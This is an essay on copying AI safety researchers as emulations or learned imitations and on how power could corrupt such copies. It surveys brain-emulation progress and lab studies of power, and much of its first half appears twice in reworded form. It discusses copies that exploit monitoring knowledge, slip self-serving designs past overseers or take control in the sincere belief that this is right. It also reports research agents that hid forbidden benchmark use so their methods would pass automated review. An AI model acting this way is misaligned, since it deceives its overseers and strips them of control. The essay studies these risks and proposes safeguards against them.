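# Safeguards for emulated safety researchers against the temptation of power

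## What it means to copy a safety researcher, and why power is the worry

AI safety researchers try to make advanced AI systems do what people want and to prevent the harm those systems could otherwise cause. Few people do this work, and some of them expect AI systems more capable than any human to arrive before they have finished it. One proposal for speeding up the work is to copy trusted researchers into software and run many copies at once, each thinking much faster than a human brain can.

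Copying a safety researcher is appealing because the copy would have that person's values and judgement, which nobody yet knows how to give reliably to a machine designed from scratch. But copies running in great numbers at great speed would hold more power than any researcher ever has. A faithful copy would also inherit the original's response to power, which perhaps nobody, including the original, has ever seen. Safeguards against this danger include choosing carefully whom to copy, testing, limiting and confining each copy, and having copies monitor one another. How well these would work depends on the kind of copy and on how a copy of a trustworthy person could become untrustworthy.

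### Emulation and imitation

A brain emulation, or upload, is software that reproduces a particular person's brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. A learned imitation is a model trained on records of someone's behaviour, or of people's behaviour in general, to act as they would, without trying to copy the structure of a brain. An "emulated researcher" is either of these put to work on AI safety.

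*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation using a definition that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom proposed in 2008. A simulation matches the original's outputs when given the same inputs and starting conditions. An emulation matches them by running the same internal chain of causes, at some chosen level of biological detail, so it behaves like the original for the same reasons. The report illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may reproduce the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make one up. An emulation would either find the memory or report that there is none. The diary holds far less information than anyone would need to work out the state of the writer's brain.

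The example bears directly on safety researchers if the childhood memory is replaced with an offer of power. Someone who has never led anything larger than a research group leaves no record of how they would behave in command of a thousand fast assistants. An imitation would have to guess from whatever else it had learned. A good enough emulation would do what the person would do, which is reassuring only if the person would behave well.

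A middle route is to train a model on recordings of brain activity. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (Davidad, Thiergart and Sandberg, 2023), a dialogue about a plan to produce human uploads before 2040, discusses this option. Lisa Thiergart thought it would give up much of the reason for trusting an upload, because training might produce a system that had the right inputs and outputs but worked differently inside and behaved unpredictably in new situations. Another participant agreed, explaining that a trained model has to generalise from examples and can do so wrongly, whereas someone who has measured the physical machinery that produces the behaviour can, in principle, calculate what it will do in a new situation. The participants feared creating a "humanish" system, one that passes for human but isn't.

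IT之家's *Claude Opus 5 接入活体小鼠脑电信号，三晚构建出数字孪生体* reports that Exin, a San Francisco start-up, has since tried the middle route on a single mouse. For three nights an AI agent chose images and sounds to present to the animal, predicted its response, compared the prediction with the recordings and adjusted its model. It repeated this cycle 2,185 times on the third night alone. Exin's chief executive said that the predictions improved every night, but no peer-reviewed paper supports the results so far. He also conceded that single responses, and responses to new kinds of stimulus, remain very hard to predict. The second limitation matters for copying a researcher, because the copy would constantly face new situations.

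### What exists in 2026

Nobody has emulated a human brain. The largest piece of one imaged in enough detail to show individual synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, is about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, people have fully checked the tracing of only 104 of the roughly 16,000 cells identified in it. Nobody has recorded the activity of more than 90% of any animal's neurons individually and at the same time. The mapping methods that work today require cutting a dead brain into very thin slices, so a researcher's brain could be mapped only after death.

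The fruit fly is the current frontier of brain mapping. *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) presents a map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system, which the HHMI Janelia research campus made with Google and other partners. The map has over 166,000 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system of adult male fruit fly*. Within days, enthusiasts had versions of the map playing video games.

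A map of this kind is not yet a working brain. The start-up Eon Systems claimed in March 2026 to have run a complete emulation of a fly's brain, with over 125,000 neurons, inside a simulated body, and it plans to do the same for a mouse within two years. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted that the brain model rested on a 2024 paper and that Eon had not released the new part, the link between brain and body. According to Троицкий вариант — Наука's *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), the brain model uses measurements of which cells connect and at how many points. Software guessed from images whether each connection excites or inhibits, and the modellers gave every neuron the same firing threshold and timing, because nobody can measure these cell by cell. Experiments on live flies have still confirmed some of the model's predictions.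 But Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, writes that "we have not uploaded flies". The fly that appears to play a rhythm game, he reports, was trained so heavily on one track that it fails on others and makes little use of what it sees.

Nobody knows how long human emulation will take, but informed estimates are similar. The Allen Institute, one of whose scientists co-wrote the report, calls it "likely a few decades away". Maximilian Schons, who led the report, gives a similar estimate in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*. He thinks people could now map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. He took up the subject hoping that emulation would make AI safer, but he is less sure of that now because AI is advancing so fast.

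Learned imitation has got much further, if you take "imitation" loosely. Language models learn from the writing of a huge number of people, and some already do safety research. In one project listed on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, agents worked on how to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one, and did better than human researchers. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) describe a similar effort more fully in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They built research agents on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 and assigned them ten known failings of language models, including deception, flattery of the user and power seeking. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, spent about half an hour training a small model with it, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. For comparison, 28 human researchers submitted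 ideas for seven of the failings. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the humans.

Although the work was real, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favors the agents. The humans had up to eight hours and a single attempt, and couldn't revise after seeing a result, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored attempts. Public benchmarks could also score these tasks, which isn't true of much safety research.

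Imitations are not copies of any particular person. Claude Opus 4.8 has no individual researcher's memories or scruples, so developers could learn nothing about it from a researcher's old colleagues. Emulation would carry over a trusted person's character, but it is probably decades away, while imitation is already in use. Safeguards that rely on knowing the original person apply fully to emulations, but they apply to imitations only to the extent that developers learn to tie an imitation to one individual. The diary example suggests this will be hard exactly where it matters.

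### The case for copying researchers

In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Anna Salamon explained why one might want to copy a safety researcher. AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a person's. She argued that most goals a powerful AI could have would be fatal to people if it pursued them hard enough, and that designing one with acceptable goals requires great precision. Emulations, by contrast, are "a relatively known quantity". They would start out with human values, for better and worse, a point she accompanied with a slide of soldiers marching.

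The centre of the argument is about time. Developers in an arms race have a reason to skimp on safety, since whoever stops to be careful may lose. Suppose, though, that one party is ahead. Salamon's example is the United States, which she puts four years ahead of the next country to the nuclear bomb. If the leader reaches emulation first and has hardware to run emulations at a thousand times human speed, then

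4 calendar years × 1,000 = 4,000 years of work

before the rival catches up. These are years of subjective time, meaning time as the emulated researcher lives it. At a hundredfold speed-up the same lead gives 400 years, and at a thousandfold one calendar day comes to about 2.7 years. The number of copies doesn't enter into the sum at all. A thousand copies working side by side would put in four million researcher-years over the same period, though a problem whose steps have to follow one another gains less from extra hands than from extra speed.

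The arithmetic counts only thinking time. Speeding up the researcher would not speed up the computers that run experiments on AI systems. At a thousandfold speed-up, the half-hour training run in the study by Chen and colleagues would last three weeks for the researcher, and a three-month run would last 250 years. Salamon mentions the computers' relative slowness as an advantage, since the AI programs that the emulations were studying would be less likely to get ahead of them. That seems right, but it also means that the 4,000 years would be mostly years of theory, with about four years' worth of experiments to check it against. Much of the value of the lead depends on whether safety problems can be solved mainly through theory under those conditions, which is an open question.

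Copying a researcher into software offers storage as well as speed. The people in charge could keep a saved state, a snapshot of the researcher at one moment, and start any number of identical copies from it. A run is the working life of one such copy, from its start at the saved state until somebody pauses or deletes it. Salamon described saving a copy of oneself at a moment of peak productivity and, on later feeling differently, choosing to "reboot from disk". She noted that Big Brother could use the same method to keep a person's goals fixed. She also thought that testing somebody repeatedly from the same starting point, then placing them in carefully defined roles, would allow more control over behaviour than any human institution has had, though moral objections might prevent it.

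She thought the plan might not help, because the brain imaging and computational neuroscience that lead to emulation could also speed up AI modelled loosely on the brain, and she was unsure which would benefit more. She also expected the period of emulation to be temporary. If human researchers can design AGI, emulated ones can do so sooner, so the period would end either with AGI or with a lasting halt to research. The copies would have a large influence on which of these happens.

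### Where a copy's power would come from

An emulated researcher has almost no formal power. It runs on hardware owned by its overseers, the people or institutions that hold the saved states and can pause, limit or delete runs. But it has advantages that would matter a great deal if the overseers became less attentive or came to rely on work they could not check.

Writers on uploads usually mention two advantages, speed and number. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, a discussion of the economist Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, points out that together these could turn a single upload into a vast population of very fast thinkers, with which humanity would be unlikely to keep up. While an overseer sleeps for eight hours, a researcher at a thousandfold speed-up lives through eleven months, which is long enough to conceive a plan, drop it and come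 back with a better one. Salamon expected copies of one person to have less trouble coordinating than strangers do. She counted that as a benefit, but also warned that a clan of copies could take over by economic means or by hacking. The neuroscientist Randal Koene had a similar fear in mind when he opened a workshop summarised in *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019). He worried that a solitary bad actor, once uploaded, might come to dominate everyone else.

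Any upload would have those advantages, but a safety researcher also brings knowledge of AI. Such a person understands how monitoring systems work and where they tend to fail, and may have built some of them. Overseers looking for weak points in their own arrangements would naturally ask someone like this for help.

Then there is authorship, which seems to me the most serious of the four advantages to overlook.

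## What it means to copy a safety researcher, and why power is the worry

AI safety researchers try to make advanced AI systems do what people want and to prevent the harm those systems could otherwise cause. There are few such researchers, and some of them expect AI systems more capable than any human to arrive before the work is finished. One proposal is to copy trusted researchers into software and have many copies work on the problem at once, each thinking much faster than a human can.

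Copying a safety researcher is appealing because the copy would have that person's values and judgement, which nobody yet knows how to give reliably to a machine designed from scratch. But many copies running at high speed would hold more power than any researcher ever has. A faithful copy would also inherit the original's response to power, which nobody, including the original, may ever have seen. The safeguards proposed for this reason are choosing carefully whom to copy, testing, limiting and confining each copy, and having copies monitor one another. How much these can be expected to help depends on the kind of copy and on how a copy of a trustworthy person could turn out to be untrustworthy.

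### Emulation and imitation

A brain emulation, or upload, is software that reproduces a particular person's brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. A learned imitation is a model trained on records of someone's behaviour, or of people's behaviour in general, to act as they would, without copying the structure of a brain. The term "emulated researcher" covers either kind when it is used to work on AI safety.

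*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation using a definition that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom proposed in 2008. A simulation produces the same outputs as the original when given the same inputs and starting conditions. An emulation does this by running the same internal chain of causes, at some chosen level of biological detail, so that it behaves like the original for the same reasons. The report gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may reproduce the writer's style and opinions very well, but the diary holds far too little information to work out the state of the writer's brain. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would either find the memory or report that there is none.

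The childhood memory example applies directly to safety researchers if the memory is replaced with an offer of power. Someone who has never led anything larger than a research group leaves no record of how they behave in command of a thousand fast assistants. An imitation would guess from whatever else it had learned. A good enough emulation would do what the person would do, which is reassuring only if the person would behave well.

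A middle route is to train a model on recordings of brain activity. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (Davidad, Thiergart and Sandberg, 2023) discusses this route in a dialogue about a plan to produce human uploads before 2040. Lisa Thiergart thought it would remove much of the reason for trusting an upload, because training might produce something that had the right inputs and outputs but worked differently inside and behaved unpredictably in unfamiliar situations. Another participant agreed, arguing that a trained model has to generalise from examples and can do so wrongly, whereas someone who has measured the physical machinery that produces the behaviour can, in principle, calculate what it will do in a new situation. One participant feared a "humanish" system, which looks and behaves like a person but works differently.

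A San Francisco start-up, Exin, has since tried the middle route on a single mouse, according to IT之家's *Claude Opus 5 接入活体小鼠脑电信号，三晚构建出数字孪生体*. For three nights an AI agent chose images and sounds to show or play to the mouse, predicted its response, compared the prediction with the recordings and adjusted its model. It did this 2,185 times on the third night. Exin's chief executive said the predictions improved every night, but no peer-reviewed paper supports the results so far. He also conceded that single responses, and responses to new kinds of stimulus, remain very hard to predict. The difficulty with new stimuli matters for copying a safety researcher, because the copy would constantly face new situations.

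### What exists in 2026

Nobody has emulated a human brain. The largest piece of human brain imaged in enough detail to show individual synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, is about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, people have fully checked the tracing of only 104 of the roughly 16,000 cells in it. No one has recorded the individual activity of more than 90% of any animal's neurons at the same time. The mapping methods that work require a dead brain cut into very thin slices, so they can't be used to copy a living researcher.

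Efforts to copy a brain have so far reached the fruit fly. *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) presents a map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system, which the research institute HHMI Janelia made with Google and other partners. The map has over 166,000 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system of adult male fruit fly*. Within two weeks, enthusiasts had versions of the fly map playing video games.

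A map of this kind is some way short of a working brain. In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems claimed to have run a complete emulation of a fly's brain, with over 125,000 neurons, inside a simulated body, and it plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years. The Decoder, in *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, noted that the brain model was based on a 2024 paper and that Eon had not released the new part, the link between brain and body. The Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, in *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), separates what was measured in the brain model from what was assumed. Researchers measured which cell connects to which, and at how many points. Software predicted the type of each connection from images, and the modellers gave every neuron the same firing threshold and timing because nobody can measure these cell by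 cell. Even so, experiments on live flies have confirmed some of the model's predictions. But Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, writes that "we have not uploaded flies". He reports that the virtual fly that appears to play a rhythm game learned one track through heavy training, fails on others and makes little use of what it sees.

No one knows how long it will take to emulate a human brain, but informed estimates tend to agree. The Allen Institute, one of whose scientists co-wrote the 2025 report, calls it "likely a few decades away". Maximilian Schons, who led that report, gives a similar estimate in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*. He is more optimistic about the mouse, whose brain he thinks people could now map in about five years for $100 million. Schons took up the subject hoping that emulation would make AI safer, but he is less sure of that now because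 AI is advancing so fast.

Learned imitation has got much further, in a loose sense of "imitation". Language models learn from the writing of enormous numbers of people, and some models already do safety research. In one project described on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, agents worked on how to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one, and they did better than human researchers. In a similar project, described in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built research agents on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and assigned them ten known failings of language models, including deception, caving in to the user's opinions, and power seeking. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, spent about half an hour training a small model with it, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours.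 For comparison, 28 human researchers submitted ideas covering seven of the failings. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the humans.

That comparison favors the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans had up to eight hours and one attempt, which they couldn't revise after seeing a result, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored tries. Public benchmarks could also score these tasks, unlike much of safety research, but the agents still did real work.

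The imitations already in use, such as Claude Opus 4.8, are not copies of any particular person. Claude Opus 4.8 has no particular researcher's memories or scruples, so a reference from somebody's old colleagues would reveal nothing about it. Emulation would carry over a trusted person's character, but it is probably decades away. Safeguards that rely on knowing the original person apply fully to emulations, but they apply to imitations only to the extent that developers learn to tie an imitation to one individual. The diary example suggests this will be hard in the cases where it matters.

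### The case for copying researchers

Anna Salamon's talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, on joint work with Carl Shulman, explains why one might want to emulate people. AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Salamon argues that most of the ways a powerful AI could rearrange the world would kill people, and that designing one that leaves human arrangements standing is like threading a needle. Emulations, by contrast, are "a relatively known quantity" to her. They would start out with human values, for better and worse, and her slide at this point showed soldiers marching.

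The centre of the argument is about time. Developers in an arms race have a reason to skimp on safety, since whoever stops to be careful may lose. Suppose, though, that one party is ahead. Salamon's example is the United States, which she puts four years ahead of the next country to the nuclear bomb. If the leader reaches emulation first and has the hardware to run emulations at a thousand times human speed, then

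4 calendar years × 1,000 = 4,000 years of work

before the rival catches up. These are years of subjective time, meaning time as the emulated researcher lives it. At a hundredfold speed-up the same lead gives 400 years, and at a thousandfold one calendar day comes to about 2.7 years. The number of copies doesn't enter into the sum at all. A thousand copies working side by side would put in four million researcher-years over the same period, though a problem whose steps have to follow one another gains less from extra hands than from extra speed.

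The arithmetic counts only thinking time. Experiments on AI systems run at the speed of computers, which would not speed up along with the researcher. For a researcher running a thousand times faster, the half-hour training run in the study by Chen and colleagues would last three weeks, and a three-month run would last 250 years. Salamon mentions the slower computers as an advantage, since emulations would find it easier to keep track of the AI programs they were studying. That seems right, but slower computers also mean that the 4,000 years would be mostly years of theory, with about four years' worth of experiments to check it against. Much of the value of the lead depends on whether theory can solve safety problems with so few experiments, which is an open question.

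Besides offering speed, software can be stored, so the people in charge could keep a saved state, a snapshot of the researcher at one moment, and start any number of identical copies from it. A run is the working life of one such copy, from its start at the saved state until somebody pauses or deletes it. Salamon described saving a copy of oneself at a moment of peak productivity and returning to it after later feeling differently about things, which she called a "reboot from disk". She remarked that Big Brother could use the same trick to keep a person's goals fixed. She also thought that testing somebody repeatedly from the same starting point, and then placing them in carefully defined roles, would make behaviour far more predictable than any institution has managed with ordinary people, though she added that moral objections might prevent it.

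She didn't claim that the plan was sure to help, because the brain imaging and computational neuroscience that lead to emulation could also speed up AI modelled on the brain, and she was unsure which would benefit more. She also expected a world with emulations to change. If human researchers can design AGI, emulated ones can do so sooner, so the period of emulation ends either with AGI or with a lasting halt to research. The copies would have a large influence on which of these happens.

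### Where a copy's power would come from

An emulated researcher formally has almost no power. It runs only with the permission of its overseers, the people or institutions that control the hardware, hold the saved states, and can pause, limit or delete runs. But it has advantages that would matter a great deal if the overseers' attention lapsed, or if they came to rely on work they could not check.

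An emulation's obvious advantages are speed and number. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, a discussion of the economist Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, points out that together they could turn a single upload into a vast population of very fast thinkers, and that humanity would be unlikely to keep up. While an overseer sleeps for eight hours, a researcher running a thousand times faster lives through eleven months, long enough to conceive a plan, drop it and come back with a better one. Salamon expected copies of one person to coordinate more easily than strangers. She counted that as a benefit, but also warned that a clan of copies could take over by economic means or by hacking. At a workshop summarised in Wiley's *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (2019), Randal Koene, who founded the Carboncopies Foundation to promote brain emulation, raised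 a similar fear that a solitary bad actor, once uploaded, might come to dominate everyone else.

Any upload would have those advantages, but a copied safety researcher would also have knowledge of AI. The researcher would understand how monitoring systems work and where they tend to fail, and may have built some of them. Overseers looking for weak points in their own arrangements would naturally ask such a person.

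Authorship is arguably the most serious of these advantages and the easiest to overlook. Safety researchers design systems that other people build and run. A copy that wanted control would not need to escape if its overseers adopted its plan for the next AI system without noticing that the plan favoured the copy. Work by Chen and colleagues gives some idea of how much influence a designer can have. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 devised training for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Around 2,400 training examples were enough to bring that version close to the released model's scores on the ten failings, though only on those. Chen and colleagues also caught cheating in 2.4% of the 1,601 agent trajectories they monitored. In some of these, an agent had hidden a forbidden step, such as the use of benchmark data, so that its method would pass the automated review. These agents stood to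 gain only a better score, but the tactic would be the same if they stood to gain more, and nobody knows how many cases the monitors missed.

### Four ways loyalty could fail

Suppose that the overseers have copied someone whom everybody trusted, and that the copy is a good one. It could still turn against them, for reasons that differ in when they arise and in who could have noticed. (A learned imitation could also misbehave because of some accident of its training that has nothing to do with the original person. Knowledge of the person is no help there, and the overseers would have to rely on tests of the copy and on limits around it.)

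The simplest case is prior ambition. The person wanted power all along, hid it, and perhaps volunteered for copying because of it. This calls for vetting, which means judging whether the person is fit for the position before copying them. Someone with a long-standing ambition has usually had chances to show it, for example in how they treated rivals or subordinates who couldn't answer back. Anything the vetting misses becomes part of the saved state, so every run begins with it.

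A dormant trait is harder to catch, because the person has nothing to hide. Someone may like being obeyed, or be ready to make exceptions for themselves, but never have had a job that let them act on it. Their record is clean, and their friends vouch for them honestly. Vetting a person's past won't reveal such a trait, so the overseers have to test the copy itself by giving a run what looks like real power and watching what it does. Since the trait is present from the start, a test on the first day can in principle bring it out.

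Corruption by power, properly speaking, changes the person: a researcher with no leaning toward misusing power at the start acquires one through years of being in charge. Long reflection or isolation can have the same effect without any power, and any change in what an emulated researcher cares about is called value drift. The remedy is to limit how much power a run has and how long it lasts, and to go back to the saved state before the change has gone far. But a researcher has to change to be useful. The uploading dialogue left open whether an early upload might resemble the patient H.M., who could not form new memories. Such an upload would be fairly safe from slow corruption, but it would also be unable to remember yesterday's results. The language-model agents in the study by Chen and colleagues are somewhere in between, since each attempt began in a fresh session and only a file of notes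 carried over.

In the last case, sincere takeover, the copy concludes after what may be centuries of subjective thought that its overseers are about to make a catastrophic mistake, and that taking control is the only responsible thing to do. It might even be right. Vetting is a poor defence because the copy has no vice to detect, such as greed or cruelty. Vetting may even make sincere takeover more likely, since a careful selector would pick the people who care most about preventing a catastrophe. Going back to the saved state may only produce a second copy that reaches the same conclusion from the same evidence. The overseers would need barriers that hold whatever the copy's motives are: confinement, which restricts what it can reach and how its work gets out; automatic checks that halt a run at a stated sign of danger; and monitors who do not share its convictions. Other copies of the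 same researcher would be doubtful monitors, because they would be apt to find the argument convincing too.

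## What experiments show about power and conduct

Psychologists have run experiments on power since at least the early 1970s, usually by giving volunteers power over one another and watching how they use it. In most of these experiments, people with power behave more selfishly. The results are much less clear on whether an honest person will stay honest after gaining power, which overseers would need to know before copying a trusted researcher.

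*Interpersonal Power* (Sturm and Antonakis, 2015) defines power as having the choices and the means to impose your will on people who can't do the same to you. By this definition, people gain power when they have more options or when more people depend on them, so an emulated researcher who only thinks fast has little. One who directs other copies has much more, as does one whose designs the overseers adopt but can't check.

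### Why power might change conduct

One explanation is that power loosens inhibition. *Power, Approach, and Inhibition* (Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson, 2003) argued that power brings rewards and freedom, so people who have it pay attention to what they might gain and act more readily on impulse, while people without it hold back because they face threats and punishment.

Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, wrote down a simple mathematical version of this idea. A leader decides how much to take, x, and gains l for each unit. Other people regard taking up to some level n as acceptable. Beyond n the leader also feels a psychological cost, c, for each further unit:

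leader's utility = L + l·x − c(p)·max(x − n, 0)

Here L is what the leader started with and p is the leader's power. The key assumption is that c falls as p rises. While c(p) is larger than l, the leader does best by stopping at n. Once c(p) falls below l, the leader does best by taking as much as possible. Power reduces the leader's discomfort in this model but doesn't change the leader's appetite for money. If people worked like this, overseers could see a researcher behave perfectly at one level of power and badly at a slightly higher one. The change is so abrupt partly because the model makes discomfort proportional to the size of the violation. If discomfort climbed more steeply, conduct would worsen more gradually.

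Another explanation is that power reveals existing traits. Sturm and Antonakis think power can profoundly change people but also frees them to express what they are already like. Its effects are therefore not always bad. In Nautilus' *Why Power Brings Out Your True Self*, the psychologist Melissa Williams sorts the traits that influence how people use power into personality, individualism, values and desire for power. On this view, overseers might be able to choose people well, provided they can detect the relevant traits in someone who has never had much power.

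These two explanations are hard to separate, because an existing trait may determine how much power changes someone. Mead (2018) investigated whether narcissism links power to corruption, and expected power to affect people with high testosterone most strongly. The University of Melbourne's *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism*, an account of the research, reports that power increased people's sense of entitlement and their readiness to exploit others, and that it is most harmful when held by those who want it most. In such people, power worsens an existing weakness.

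Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI safety, offered an evolutionary explanation in two blog posts in October 2008. One of them, *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, suggests that humans evolved to believe sincerely that they are morally better than the people in charge, to replace them, and then to become corrupt in turn. On this account, the rebels don't plan to become corrupt, but inherit the tendency from ancestors who did the same and had more children as a result. So a person's conclusion that seizing power would be best for everybody is poor evidence that it would be, because a human brain is liable to reach that conclusion whether or not it is true. Yudkowsky calls this running on "corrupted hardware".

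His remedy for the sincere takeover described earlier is a rule against cheating to seize power for the good of the tribe, even when doing so really would be good for the tribe. He chose this odd wording because, if the rule covered only cases where seizing power *seems* beneficial, people would reply that in their case it really is.

The summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Why Does Power Corrupt?*, a page that reintroduces the companion post, adds that people can overcome the evolved tendency. A commenter there suggests that misrule can arise without any special evolutionary history, when rulers have bad ideas and keep believing them because everyone around them agrees. A researcher working mainly with copies of the same person would be in some danger of this too.

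Yudkowsky's account is an argument, not an experimental result, and one could easily give a different evolutionary explanation. Keltner (2008) also draws on studies of primates, but uses them for a model in which the powerful and the people around them influence each other. Yudkowsky's account is worth taking seriously here because of what it implies for testing. If he is right, a researcher who is going wrong will honestly report good intentions, so asking about motives will reveal very little.

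### Managers and moral identity

In the 1972 paper *Does Power Corrupt?*, David Kipnis compared managers in a simulated workplace who had formal power over their workers with managers who had none. Bendahan and colleagues cite the paper as showing that power produces a sense of entitlement, emotional distance and self-interest. *Power corrupts, but control doesn't* adds that power made people less willing to maintain close relationships. Other psychologists cite Kipnis as showing that powerful people take credit for what others have done.

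Surprisingly few people seem to have tried to check this experiment, given how often it is cited. MacLellan (2013), in *Replication of Kipnis' "Does power corrupt?"*, looked for an earlier replication among all the articles that cited the paper, then asked experts in the field, and found none. The finding may well be correct despite forty years without a known attempt to repeat it, but the number of citations is not evidence that it is.

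Kipnis compared people with and without power, which leaves open whether some people resist it better than others. DeCelles, DeRue, Margolis and Ceranic (2012) studied moral identity, which is how important being moral is to a person's sense of self. They found that people with a weak moral identity were more prone to act in their own interest when given power. This suggests that power would corrupt people with a strong moral identity less, and that overseers could look for such people when choosing whom to copy.

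Bendahan and colleagues predicted that power would corrupt dishonest leaders more than honest ones, and tested this in an experiment with real money.

### Honest leaders with other people's money

Two experiments used versions of the dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide some money and the others must accept it. The simpler experiment involved 478 business students in Switzerland, 162 of whom were randomly made leaders. Each leader had either one follower or three and made a single anonymous decision.

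The leader's default option was to take 220 points and give each follower 190, with 100 points worth $5.60. Leaders could instead give everyone 210. A selfish option gave the leader 50 points more than the default and cost the followers 60 in total. Some leaders also had a very selfish option, which gave them 150 more than the default and cost the followers 180 in total, so both selfish options reduced the group's combined earnings.

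Leaders with one follower and no very selfish option had an estimated 39% chance of choosing selfishly. Having three followers alone raised this to 61%, having the very selfish option alone raised it to 59%, and having both raised it to 78%. The followers were sitting in the same room, but the leaders didn't know which people were theirs.

In the more ambitious experiment, 168 leaders made 15 decisions each. Several weeks earlier, they had completed a personality questionnaire that included a measure of honesty. Just before the game, the experimenters asked all participants what a responsible leader should do. About 81% picked the default, 16% picked the even split and 3% picked the selfish option. The experimenters announced this result, so every leader knew what the others thought was right.

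All leaders began with one follower. For 72 of them, chosen at random, the experimenters added two followers after five rounds and a very selfish option after ten. The other 96 stayed as they were. The payments, in points for the leader and for each follower, were as follows:

| Choice | One follower | Three followers | Three followers and the extra option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 100 and 70 | 100 and 70 | 100 and 70 |
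| Even split | 90 and 90 | 90 and 90 | 90 and 90 |
| Selfish | 150 and 10 | 150 and 50 | 150 and 50 |
| Very selfish | not available | not available | 250 and 10 |

In an experiment by Bendahan and colleagues, leaders who gained power became more selfish. Their estimated probability of choosing selfishly in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20% to 25% and then to 39%, while for the other leaders it stayed between 13% and 15%. Many leaders also acted against their own stated standards. Among those who had said beforehand that a responsible leader would not choose the selfish option, 81% of the more powerful group chose it at least once in the last ten rounds. Even in the less powerful group, 53% did.

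Honesty predicted how leaders behaved at the start better than anything else in the model, including how selfishly they had played an earlier game. But when honest leaders gained power, their conduct deteriorated at about the same rate as everyone else's. Bendahan and colleagues rejected their own prediction and concluded that honesty "did not shield leaders" from the effect of power.

This is probably the most important laboratory result for anyone planning to copy a trusted researcher, so it should be read carefully. Honest leaders were still behaving better than dishonest ones at the end, though by a smaller margin. Across all the leaders, the correlation between honesty and the number of selfish choices was −0.30 in the first stage, −0.32 in the second and −0.22 in the third. Overseers choosing someone from this group to copy would still do better to pick an honest leader.

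The experiment was also too small to rule out some protection. Bendahan and colleagues report how strongly power increased the growth in selfish choices for leaders with high and with low testosterone, and the midpoint is 1.36 in the model's units. Each standard deviation of extra honesty changed this effect by an estimated +0.15, which is in the wrong direction for protection. Working back from the reported test statistic gives a standard error of about 0.28, so the 95% confidence interval is

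0.15 ± 1.96 × 0.28, or roughly −0.4 to +0.7.

At the favourable end of this range, an extra standard deviation of honesty would reduce power's effect by about 30%, while at the other end it would increase the effect by about 50%. An exceptionally honest person might therefore be well protected or not protected at all, so "honesty did not shield leaders" is more definite than the data justify.

Another problem with the measure is that candidates for copying would have a strong reason to lie about their honesty, while students filling in an anonymous questionnaire had little reason to.

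### What grew along with power

Leaders' power grew during the game, and as they gained followers, the same selfish choice also did less harm to each one. A single follower lost 60 points ($1.20), while three followers lost 20 points (40 cents) each. Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge that leaders may have felt better about harming each person less. They also point out that officials who raid public funds do much the same thing on a larger scale.

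The extra option tripled what a leader could gain by being selfish, from $1 a round to $3. Most of the deterioration came when this option was added. The earlier increase, when leaders gained followers but no new option, was only borderline significant (p = 0.06). A sceptic could say that leaders took more simply because more was available.

I don't think this objection fully succeeds, because in the single-decision experiment having more followers had a clear effect even though the prize stayed the same.

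The distinction may not matter much to overseers, because as an emulated researcher gained power, the potential rewards would also grow, and the people who stood to lose would become more numerous and more remote.

The other leaders' power stayed the same for all 15 rounds, and they behaved about as well at the end as at the beginning. The experiment is therefore evidence that *more* power makes people worse, but it provides very little evidence about whether holding power for *longer* does. To test that, the experimenters would have needed a group that had a lot of power from the first round and kept it. Such a group would also have been the closest match for an emulated researcher whose position stays the same for subjective years.

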